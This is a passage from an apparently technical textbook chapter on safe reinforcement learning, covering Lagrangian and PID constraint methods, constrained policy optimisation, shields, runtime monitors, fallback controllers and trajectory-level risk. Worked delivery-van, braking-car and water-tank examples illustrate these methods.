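If an episode is one van route and c is 1 for an overflow, J_C is the share of routes that overflow and d, the risk budget, is the limit on that share. The limit applies to the average over all routes, so safer routes can offset riskier ones.

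The Lagrangian method combines the two parts into one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and searches for a policy that maximises it and a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimises it. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate J_C.
2. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
3. Update the policy to increase the expected sum of r − λc.

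The penalty weight λ rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy stays below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of constraint violation.

In the van example, suppose a ninth customer is always worth 6 km and the policy chooses only between eight and nine customers. Suppose also that η is 100 and each round of training finds the best policy for the current penalty.

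| Round | Penalty (km) | Customers | Share of routes that overflow | Change in penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 13.3% | +8.3 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 9 | 13.3% | +8.3 |
| 7 | 50.0 | 8 | 0.9% | −4.1 |
| 8 | 45.9 | 9 | 13.3% | +8.3 |
| 9 | 54.2 | 8 | 0.9% | −4.1 |
| 10 | 50.1 | 8 | 0.9% | −4.1 |
| 11 | 46.1 | 9 | 13.3% | +8.3 |

Over many rounds, the policy takes nine customers about a third of the time and the average overflow rate approaches 5%. But each policy in the sequence has a rate of either 0.9% or 13.3%, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest one gets one of those two rates.

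In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy, so the classical Lagrangian method can also fail. They add the multiplier to the policy's observation and keep updating it during operation. Once deployed, the van would then alternate between eight and nine customers in the right proportion.

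### Oscillation and the PID remedy

In practice a policy changes gradually, which delays its response to the penalty. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show a training run in which the cost and the multiplier rise and fall in waves a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. By then the penalty is too high and pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls until it is too low, and the cost overshoots again. Convergence proofs usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this can allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

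They compare the standard update with an integral controller, a device that responds only to the accumulated error. Engineers usually add two terms to such a controller, which gives proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control. With eₖ = J_C(πₖ) − d as the error in round k, the multiplier becomes

λₖ = max(0, K_I Σeⱼ + K_P eₖ + K_D(eₖ − eₖ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all rounds up to k. The integral term finds the long-run price. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls below. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues note that it can also cause instability. With gradual updates and enough damping, the van policy could settle at a penalty of 48.4 km and a probability of one third for the ninth customer.

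Stooke and colleagues report far fewer violations during training and the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after much tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) found PID control very sensitive to K_D, with violation rates on one task ranging from 51% to almost 100%.

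*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the Lagrangian being linear in λ for a fixed policy. The exact best response is therefore either zero or the largest multiplier allowed, and the paper's method is designed to avoid this jump. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to output a separate multiplier for each state, which could penalise risk more heavily where the gain from it is larger. Such a network can oscillate more than a single multiplier and can wrongly penalise safe states near a hazard, so the method adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise it.

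### Limiting each policy update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which aims to keep every policy during training close to the cost limit d. From the current policy πₖ, CPO looks for a new policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to two conditions. The new policy's estimated cost must be at most d, and its action probabilities must differ from those of πₖ by no more than δ on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second condition is necessary because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the estimates of reward and cost use only samples from πₖ and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it.

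Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest expected change in discounted future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy and then following the old one. (It has nothing to do with the risk budget ε.) For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400 times ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless ε_C is below about 0.07, and a single dangerous state can push it above that. The bound also assumes an exact solution of each update, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

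The theoretical guarantees differ in when they apply.

| Method | Guarantee | When it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty above the threshold | No violations, if they are avoidable, the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is exactly optimal | After training |
| Lagrangian | Expected cost within the limit, if training converges | After training |
| PID-Lagrangian | Same target as the Lagrangian method, with no proven limit on overshoot | After training |
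| CPO | Expected cost exceeds the limit by no more than the bound | After each update |

The last three limit an average, so individual episodes can still far exceed d. In one simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, CPO's mean cost per episode was about 17, but a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 53 or more.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is not negotiable. Their first objection is that some solutions cannot be reached with any fixed penalty weight. In their example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, gives x = π/6. No λ gives this solution in the penalised version, which minimises cos x + λ sin x. For λ below 1, the solution is x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and for λ above 1 it is x = 0, which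 is stricter than necessary. The example also works with other limits between 0 and 1.

The same can happen to the van. Suppose it has seven customers, and two more live next to each other in a remote village. Taking both saves 21 km, but taking one saves only 1 km because another van still has to drive there for the other.

| Customers | Distance saved (km) | Chance of overflow | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 150 | Score at λ = 200 |
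| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 9 | 21 | 13.3% | 7.7 | 1.0 | −5.7 |

With a limit of 5% on every route, eight customers is the best permitted choice, but no penalty gives it the highest score. When the penalty reaches about 158 km, the optimal policy switches from nine customers directly to seven.

The second objection concerns tuning. A penalty weight sets a trade-off rather than a level, so the designer has to train a model, measure the result and try again. Ramirez and colleagues describe two examples, both from classification rather than control. In the first, a neural network had to set half its weights to zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs. In the second, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 penalty weights came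 within a percentage point of that target, while the Lagrangian method did so for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. The researchers concede that a finer grid might well have contained a suitable weight.

A final objection is that a fixed penalty hides the requirement. If a company raises its risk budget from 5% to 8%, anyone can see and contest the change. Lowering the penalty λ from 100 to 80 can have the same effect while looking like routine tuning.

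One can defend penalties on several grounds. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences, such as avoiding return trips when the only harm is wasted fuel, and that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. Even in their cosine example, the plain Lagrangian method does not converge without damping. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may also break it on new data, whichever method enforced it.

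The first objection also does not apply when the limit is zero. In the cosine example, the solution under the limit sin x ≤ 0 is x = 0, and the penalty gives the same solution for any λ above 1. This is consistent with the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, which shows, without assuming convexity, that a large enough penalty recovers the best safe policy.

If the limit applies to the average over all routes, a policy may randomise. Taking both villagers on 37.5% of such routes and neither on the rest keeps the average overflow rate at 5% and saves an average of 7.9 km per route, compared with 1 km from always taking one. Always taking one, which is not optimal under any penalty, is therefore not the best option here either, although a fixed penalty still gives no reason to choose this particular mixture. If the limit applies to every route, randomising does not help, because each nine-customer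 route still has a 13.3% chance of overflow.

Another approach is to penalise whole episodes that exceed a cost limit, rather than individual violations. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state. An infinite penalty is equivalent to requiring every episode to stay within the limit, and other settings correspond to limits on a quantile or on CVaR. *Saute RL* uses the infinite penalty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded adjustment to the reward, which makes it possible to limit both the lost reward and the violations during learning.

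Chaudhary and colleagues penalise the amount by which a quantile, estimated from many simulated trajectories, exceeds its limit. For the van at ε = 5%, the 95% quantile of demand is 94.0 with eight customers and 104.8 with nine. An eight-customer route incurs no penalty, however large λ is, and a nine-customer route incurs a penalty of 4.8λ. Any λ above 1.3 km per unit of excess outweighs a saving of 6 km, and any λ above 4.2 outweighs 20 km, which makes eight customers the best choice in the village example. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties of this kind from their criticism because they apply only once the constraint itself is broken. But training has to estimate the quantile for each route, with the same demand model and the same sampling errors as a feasibility check.

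## Shields, runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A feasibility check for the van can consider one decision at a time, because the policy can end an acceptable route at any point and the route stays acceptable. A moving system, however, can satisfy every limit now and still be unable to satisfy them all a few seconds later.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at v = 20 m/s and can brake at no more than b = 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 m to stop. At 30 m from the wall, the car hasn't broken any limit yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash.

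Suppose a controller issues a command every half second, and a one-step check accepts any command that leaves the car short of the wall half a second later. At a constant 20 m/s, the car covers 10 m per step, so the check accepts "hold speed" at 50, 40, 30 and 20 m from the wall and first rejects it at 10 m. Even if the car then brakes fully, at 5 m/s², it hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 10) = 17.3 m/s, or 62 km/h.

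A better check keeps the car inside its recoverable set, the states from which some sequence of commands can keep it within the limits from then on. Here, the set contains the states with a distance d ≥ v²/(2b). The check computes the state after the proposed command and accepts the command only if that state is in the set. From 50 m at 20 m/s, holding speed leads to 40 m at 20 m/s, which just passes. Accelerating at 2 m/s² leads to 39.75 m at 21 m/s, where the car would need 44.1 m to stop, so the check rejects that command.

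Most systems have no such simple formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the set from a model of the dynamics. The designer supplies a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when state s breaks a limit. In the form that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give, the method then solves

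V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the next state. V(s) is the smallest margin that occurs if the system takes the best possible actions from s onwards. A negative value means that it will break a limit whatever it does. If ℓ is the car's distance to the wall, V is d − v²/(2b), which gives +10 m for the car at 50 m and −10 m for the car at 30 m. The drawback is the cost of the computation. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, note that it grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which rules it out for a full model of a legged robot.

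### Synthesising a shield

For a small discrete model, a program can compute the recoverable set exactly and list the permitted actions for every state. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem et al., 2015) proposed this for reactive systems such as hardware designs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem et al., 2017) adapted it to learned policies. The second paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A policy opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

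1. **Specification.** The designer writes the limits in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. "The tank never runs dry" becomes G(level > 0). The valve rule becomes G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), along with its mirror image for opening. A program translates the formulas into an automaton, a finite set of states with an error state for violations. Its states record how long the valve has kept its setting.
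2. **Abstract model.** The designer describes what the tank can do, without probabilities. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. How energy use depends on the water level does not matter for safety, so the model leaves it out.
3. **Safety game.** The program combines the automaton and the model into a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the model permits, and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the game never reaches an error state. The states from which it can always win form the winning region, which is the recoverable set of the combined model.
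4. **Allowed actions.** In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead back into the winning region.

To find the winning region, the program starts with all states that break no limit. It removes every state from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the tank, suppose the valve is open and must stay open for one more second. Two litres may flow in and none out, so the program removes any level above 97, which could reach 100. With two compulsory seconds left, the highest winning level is 95. Just before the valve opens, with three seconds ahead, it is 93, and the finished shield prevents the valve from opening above that level. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which the tank may lose 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level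 reaches 4.

The shield is designed for the worst case. At 94 litres, the level would probably stay below 100 because someone is likely to be using hot water, but the model allows zero outflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some system consistent with the model could then break the specification, whatever the policy did afterwards. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that when the state is fully visible and the game can be won, a least restrictive correct mask always exists and consists of all actions that stay in the winning region.

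The shield can mask actions before the policy chooses, or it can run after the policy and replace a rejected action. In the second arrangement, the policy may rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that passes. In the examples for which Alshiekh and colleagues report a time, computing the shields took two seconds or less, because the work depends on the specification and the abstract model but not on the policy's network.

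If the real tank does something that the abstract model excludes, such as losing 3 litres in a second, the game counts as won from then on, because a controller only has to succeed in environments that match the model. The shield then allows every action, so a designer should treat this event as an alarm and hand control to something else.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A synthesised shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation. For the van with normally distributed demand, it would block even the visit to the first customer. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities and allows actions whose risk of a violation is small enough.

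Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the system takes this action now and the safest available actions afterwards. Let R_k(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s already breaks a limit. Otherwise R₀(s) = 0, and each further step follows from the one before:

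R_k(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) R_{k−1}(s′)

The sum inside this formula is the risk of action a with a look-ahead of k steps. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state whose lowest risk is 1%, and with probability 0.1 to a state whose lowest risk is 30%. The action's risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, so it passes at a threshold of 5%. A program calculates these numbers once, before training, and the shield looks them up. Pranger and Könighofer's software currently has to list every state of the model explicitly, which limits it to small models.

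An earlier version, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), uses a relative test. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the risk of the safest action, where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the limit is 2% when the safest action has a risk of 1%, and 60% when it has a risk of 30%. The safest action always passes this test, but δ sets no fixed ceiling on the risk. Jansen and colleagues defend the relative rule by arguing that in some states every action is dangerous, but one may still be much less dangerous than the others.

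Both tests assume that the policy will act as safely as possible after the current step, but it may take the full permitted risk again at each later step. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that the relative shield therefore gives no safety guarantee for a whole run. They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total probability of failure and leave every safe policy unrestricted.

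A small example proves that a shield given only the current state and proposed action cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of failure without interfering with acceptable policies. A system moves to state A or state B with probability 0.5 each. Each state offers a harmless action and a dangerous one that always causes failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one state is acceptable because it fails half the time, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When a policy proposes the dangerous action in A, the shield cannot distinguish these policies because it has no information about what the policy would do in B. Allowing the action in both states permits the policy that always fails, while blocking it in either state interferes with an acceptable policy.

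A shield must assume something about the branches that did not occur. Heck and colleagues examine a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst behaviour on those branches, and an optimistic one, which assumes the safest. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a classical shield. The optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its guarantee is weaker. They also build shields step by step from recorded histories. These shields always respect the limit and become more permissive as the record grows, but they may need a very large record. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead extends the state with a bound on the remaining risk. Any policy that uses this extended state and chooses only actions the shield allows is then safe.

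### Learning the probabilities during use

All of these shields need transition probabilities, which a designer rarely has. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the designer knows which states can follow each state. Their program counts transitions as the policy trains. Every 1,000 episodes, it turns the counts into an interval for each probability and computes a new shield.

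When the risk of an action is estimated as an interval, a shield can use either the upper or the lower end. If the data place the risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. The intervals narrow slowly as observations accumulate. For a single transition probability at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of ±14 percentage points after 100 observations and ±1.4 after 10,000. Covering all transitions at once requires wider intervals.

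A robust shield also hinders its own improvement because it blocks actions it has little data on, so the policy never tries them and no new data are collected. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the policy pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, 5% of the time. This improves the estimates, but the shield then does not cover every action in training, so the method is unsuitable where even one violation in training would be unacceptable.

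The tests used five small simulated environments, with a look-ahead of 100 steps and a threshold of 5%. The length of the look-ahead mattered a great deal. In one environment, the policy chooses at the start between a safe road and a dangerous one with a higher reward, then follows that road for 100 steps.

| Look-ahead (steps) | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes |
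| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield had no effect on the choice of road, and the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as a policy trained without a shield. In the other environment in the table, the policy collects points near a gravity well that may drag it in. The trade-off between reward and safety is gradual there. A shield computed by the same method from the true probabilities reached a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, compared with 8.27 and 4.0% for the learned shield. Most of the lost reward in this environment therefore comes from not knowing the probabilities.

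### What a runtime monitor can decide

Runtime verification uses the same kind of specification as a shield but does not change the system's actions. A runtime monitor checks the trace, the sequence of observations and actions so far, against a formula. Because the run has not ended, the monitor needs three verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

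Which verdicts can occur depends on the formula. For the water tank:

| Specification | Formula | Possible verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tank never runs dry | G(level > 0) | "false" once it is dry, otherwise "undecided" |
| The level exceeds 50 at some point | F(level > 50) | "true" once it does, otherwise "undecided" |
| The level exceeds 50 again and again, for ever | G F(level > 50) | always "undecided" |

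No finite trace can confirm or refute the last formula, because its truth depends on an infinite future. The same applies to "every request eventually receives an answer". To monitor such a requirement, a designer has to add a deadline, such as "within 60 seconds", so that the monitor can report a violation when the deadline passes.

Alshiekh and colleagues restrict their shields to safety specifications, in which every violation shows up after finitely many steps. A monitor for such a specification will detect any violation, but often too late to prevent it. If the specification requires a car's distance to a wall to stay above zero, the monitor reports "undecided" at 30 m and "false" on impact. The specification does not include the braking distance, so the monitor treats an instant stop from 20 m/s as a possible continuation.

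An enforcer, such as a shield, must intervene while an acceptable action still exists, which for this car means no later than 40 m. It therefore needs a model of the dynamics as well as the specification. A monitor can be part of an enforcer if it tests a condition that already includes the dynamics, such as d ≥ v²/(2b) or V(s) ≥ 0.

Some failures are hard to write as formulas. Nakamura and colleagues want a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They train a network to predict how camera images change with the robot's actions, and a classifier to recognise spills. They then solve the reachability equation approximately on the network's internal representation. This gives them a monitor that detects when a spill has become unavoidable and a policy that tries to prevent spills. In simulation, the method reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy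 trained on demonstrations. They point out that even a perfect solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the model and classifier.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a monitor with a fallback controller. The fallback is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully, and it runs beside a more capable but less trustworthy controller, which can be a learned policy.

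1. The policy and the fallback controller each compute a command.
2. A decision module predicts the state at the end of the period under the policy's command.
3. If that state lies in a region where engineers have proved the fallback controller safe, the module executes the policy's command.
4. Otherwise it executes the fallback controller's command, and returns control to the policy once the state is well inside the region again.

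The module needs a model that is accurate for one control period. Engineers do most of the work beforehand, by proving that the fallback controller keeps the system within limits from every state in the region.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes this arrangement, under the name "run-time assurance", for aircraft with functions too complex for conventional certification. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft's behaviour, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when the aircraft is about to leave its permitted bounds. The first edition, from 2017, applied to unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. As with Simplex, the evidence for safety concerns the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so the complex function can remain unverified.

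The test and the fallback can be very short programs. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) includes two such programs for a neural network that steers a quadcopter from its tilt angle η and rate of rotation ω. The program from an earlier method, VRL, predicts the next state under the network's command and evaluates a degree-four polynomial at that state. If the result is positive, the state is unsafe, and the program replaces the command with −0.12η − 0.97ω.

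A method called Aegis produces a program that computes u = −0.48η − 1.29ω, a linear rule that a verification procedure has shown to be safe. The program uses neither a prediction nor a polynomial. If the network's command differs from u by more than 0.59, the program executes u instead. For example, when η = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, u is −0.306, so the program allows a command of 0.2, which differs by 0.506, but replaces a command of 0.4, which differs by 0.706.

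Shi and colleagues report that the Aegis programs corrected every unsafe command in their tests, added 2.2 times less delay than VRL's and intervened 1.5 times less often on average. The verification applies to the linear rule itself. A search designed to reduce unnecessary interventions set the band's width at 0.59. The network can issue any command within the band, but a command outside it fails the check even if it is harmless.

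### Barrier filters and predictive filters

Switching to a fallback controller can be abrupt. A control-barrier filter instead changes the policy's command as little as possible at every step. It limits how quickly a barrier function B(s) may fall, where B is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge.

1. Take the policy's command and the current value B(s).
2. Find the command closest to the policy's for which the next state s′ satisfies B(s′) ≥ (1 − α)B(s), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
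3. Execute that command.

In the car example, let B be d − v²/(2b) and α = 0.5. At 50 m and 20 m/s, B is 10 m, so it may fall no lower than 5 m in the next half second. Holding speed would reduce it to 0, so the car must brake at 2.4 m/s² or more. The barrier filter therefore brakes earlier and more gently than the plain recoverability test, which would let the car hold its speed here and then require full braking at 40 m.

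B is hard to find. Suppose a designer uses the distance d to the wall as B. At 20 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the condition allows the car to hold its speed, because d falls by exactly half, to 10 m. At 10 m, the next distance must be at least 5 m, but even full braking leaves only 0.6 m, so no command satisfies the condition. A valid barrier function must guarantee that a suitable command exists everywhere in the permitted region, so the designer must know the dynamics and the limits on the commands. With a valid function, the search in step 2 is, for many systems, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. Shirwatkar and colleagues consider valid barrier functions exceptionally hard to construct for legged robots, whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. Simplified models can make the problem tractable, but an unmodelled contact then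 invalidates the guarantee.

A predictive filter needs no formula because it searches at every step for a way to reach safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) outlines a version for linear systems.

1. Predict the state after the policy's command.
2. Ask a planner for a sequence of commands that keeps the system within its limits from that state onwards.
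3. If the planner finds one, execute the policy's command.
4. Otherwise, plan from the current state and execute the first command of that plan.

Step 4 always succeeds if the dynamics model is right, because the planner already established in the previous round that a plan exists from the current state. The planner must find a feasible plan within one control period whenever one exists. This is realistic for linear dynamics and much harder for nonlinear dynamics.

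Shirwatkar and colleagues apply the idea to a four-legged robot, using a full physics simulation but without the guarantee. A planner proposes footsteps, and a learned policy moves the joints to follow them. The filter simulates the next five footsteps. If it predicts a violation, such as a collision, it runs three rounds, each of which tries 512 variations of the plan and combines them, weighting higher-scoring ones more. The filter runs three times a second, while the policy issues joint commands 50 times a second. A check decides whether the filter intervenes, but the limits enter the score as penalties, so the choice of replacement trades off task performance against safety. The filter assumes that the position and shape of every obstacle are known. In simulated cluttered rooms, the robot touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode on average, fewer than with a barrier filter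 or a reachability filter based on a simplified model.

### Model Predictive Shielding

Bastani's own method needs no planner. It tests the policy's command by simulating what a particular fallback controller would do next. The designer supplies this controller and an invariant set, meaning states from which the controller keeps the system safe indefinitely. For a car, the controller could be "brake fully", and the invariant set would consist of all states in which the car stands still in front of the wall. At each step:

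1. Simulate one step with the policy's command.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the invariant set without breaking a limit, execute the policy's command.
4. If it does not, or if the computation runs out of time, execute the fallback controller's command.

A system that starts in the invariant set never breaks a limit under this scheme, which can be shown by induction. Suppose the fallback controller can bring the system from its current state to the invariant set within N steps. If the policy's command passes the test, the fallback controller can also do this from the next state, because that is what the test checks. If the command fails, the fallback controller moves the system one step along a path to the invariant set, so the set is still within reach from the next state. The property therefore holds at every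 step.

The fallback controller has two parts. One keeps the system near a resting point, such as a walking robot standing upright, and must be proven to do so. The other steers the system towards such a point and needs no proof, because the simulation tests it each time. Bastani trains this second part by reinforcement learning. If it performs poorly, the shield intervenes more often but remains safe. For example, a car whose fallback controller brakes at only 3 m/s² needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the shield would take over much earlier than necessary. The policy regains control as soon as one of its commands passes the test, even if the car is still moving.

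Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart should move to the right at a set speed while the pole stays within 0.15 radians (8.6°) of vertical. He trained the policy on runs of 200 steps and used N = 100. On runs of the same length, the policy stayed within the limit without a shield, so adding one prevented no violations and reduced the distance the cart covered. When the shield's fallback controller had only the balancing part, the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the invariant set.

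Bastani then extended the runs to 1,000 steps without retraining. The unshielded policy still covered a good distance, but the share of visited states within the angle limit fell to almost zero. With the shield, it remained at 100%. Only the run length changed, although Bastani presents this as an example of a changed environment. The cart and pole still followed the same equations, which the shield used in its simulations. The experiment therefore shows that the shield can correct a policy outside its training conditions, but it does not test a shield whose own model has become wrong.

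In this example, the guarantee also does not strictly hold for the cart's real equations, because Bastani replaces them with a polynomial approximation to compute the invariant set. He acknowledges this but considers the approximation accurate enough in practice.

### Assumptions and empty accepted sets

Each guarantee depends on a check model and on a few conditions that the designer has to verify separately.

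| Method | The guarantee requires | If no proposed action passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthesised shield | The abstract model covers everything the system can do | Cannot happen while the model holds |
| Probabilistic shield | Correct probabilities and a long enough look-ahead | The shield allows the least risky actions |
| Simplex | An accurate one-step prediction and a proof for the fallback controller | The fallback controller takes over |
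| Barrier filter | Known dynamics and a valid barrier function | The designer must add a rule, such as full braking |
| Predictive filter | Known dynamics and a planner that finds any existing plan in time | The system follows a plan from the current state |
| Model Predictive Shielding | Known deterministic dynamics, accurate sensing and a start in the invariant set | The fallback controller takes over |

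A wrong model undermines shields, runtime monitors and fallback controllers alike. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the check still lets it hold its speed of 20 m/s until it is 40 m from the wall. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40) = 8.9 m/s. The designer can prevent this by using the weakest braking expected on any road, although the car will then stop earlier on dry roads. With 4 m/s² in the formula, the check requires 50 m.

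If the model is right, a fallback controller or a winning region ensures that some acceptable action always exists. A probabilistic shield with a fixed threshold does not guarantee this, because the system can by chance reach a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold. In such a state, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk, and the shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. Both rules keep the system running, but the threshold no longer limits the risk.

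In one of the five environments of Brorholt and colleagues, an aircraft has to keep its distance from another that changes altitude at random. Most of the time, no action met the 5% threshold according to the learned model, so the shield fell back on the relative rule. The final policies failed in 8.3% of episodes, which is above the threshold. The robust reading of the intervals contributed to this by making unfamiliar routes appear riskier than the familiar one, so the shield kept the policy on a mediocre route even where a safer one may have existed.

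## Risk over a whole trajectory

Even when every action passes a check with a fixed risk threshold, the risk over the whole run can be far higher than that threshold. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 50 moves, each with an independent 1% risk of touching a shelf. The chance of at least one contact is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Risk accumulates across a fleet of vans in the same way. A single eight-customer route has a 0.9% chance of overflowing, but a company that sends out 30 of them a day has at least one overflow on about 24% of days.

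### Dividing the risk among the steps

The simplest remedy is the union bound, which is the Bonferroni inequality applied to steps instead of limits. To limit the risk over a 50-step run to 5%, a designer can allow 5%/50 = 0.1% per step. If the robot's position error follows a normal distribution, the factor z in the safety margin rises from 2.33 to 3.09, which makes the margin a third wider.

With independent steps the bound is nearly exact, since a 0.1% risk at each of 50 steps gives a total risk of 4.9%, against a bound of 5%. The bound is much too strict when errors persist. If a miscalibrated sensor shifts the robot's estimated position by the same amount for an entire run, the robot tends to touch several shelves or none. If contacts always coincided, a 5% risk limit per step would also limit the risk for the whole run to 5%. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control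 and Optimization* (2020) avoids a fixed division of the risk. Its algorithm moves each constraint limit inwards by a margin called a backoff, and searches for the smallest backoffs that satisfy a joint chance constraint.

Long runs are harder because the union bound allows less risk per step. For 5,000 moves, it leaves 0.001% per step, which raises z to 4.26, and few designers know an error distribution that far into its tail. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that no policy can guarantee a given probability of safety over an infinite run if the disturbances have no upper bound. They instead require that whenever the system is in a safe state, the next T states are all safe with probability at least 1 − α. Risk can still accumulate over longer runs. With α = 5% and T = 50, the risk of reaching an unsafe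 state within 500 steps can be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A check could look further ahead, but Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) warn in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that this may take too much computation for real-time control. Their method keeps the long-run probability of safety from falling below its target by placing a condition on the immediate decision, so the controller needs only a short look-ahead.

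### Four meanings of "safe"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use at least four different requirements. For a run of T steps, let cₜ be 1 if step t breaks the limit and 0 otherwise.

| Requirement | Formula |
| --- | --- |
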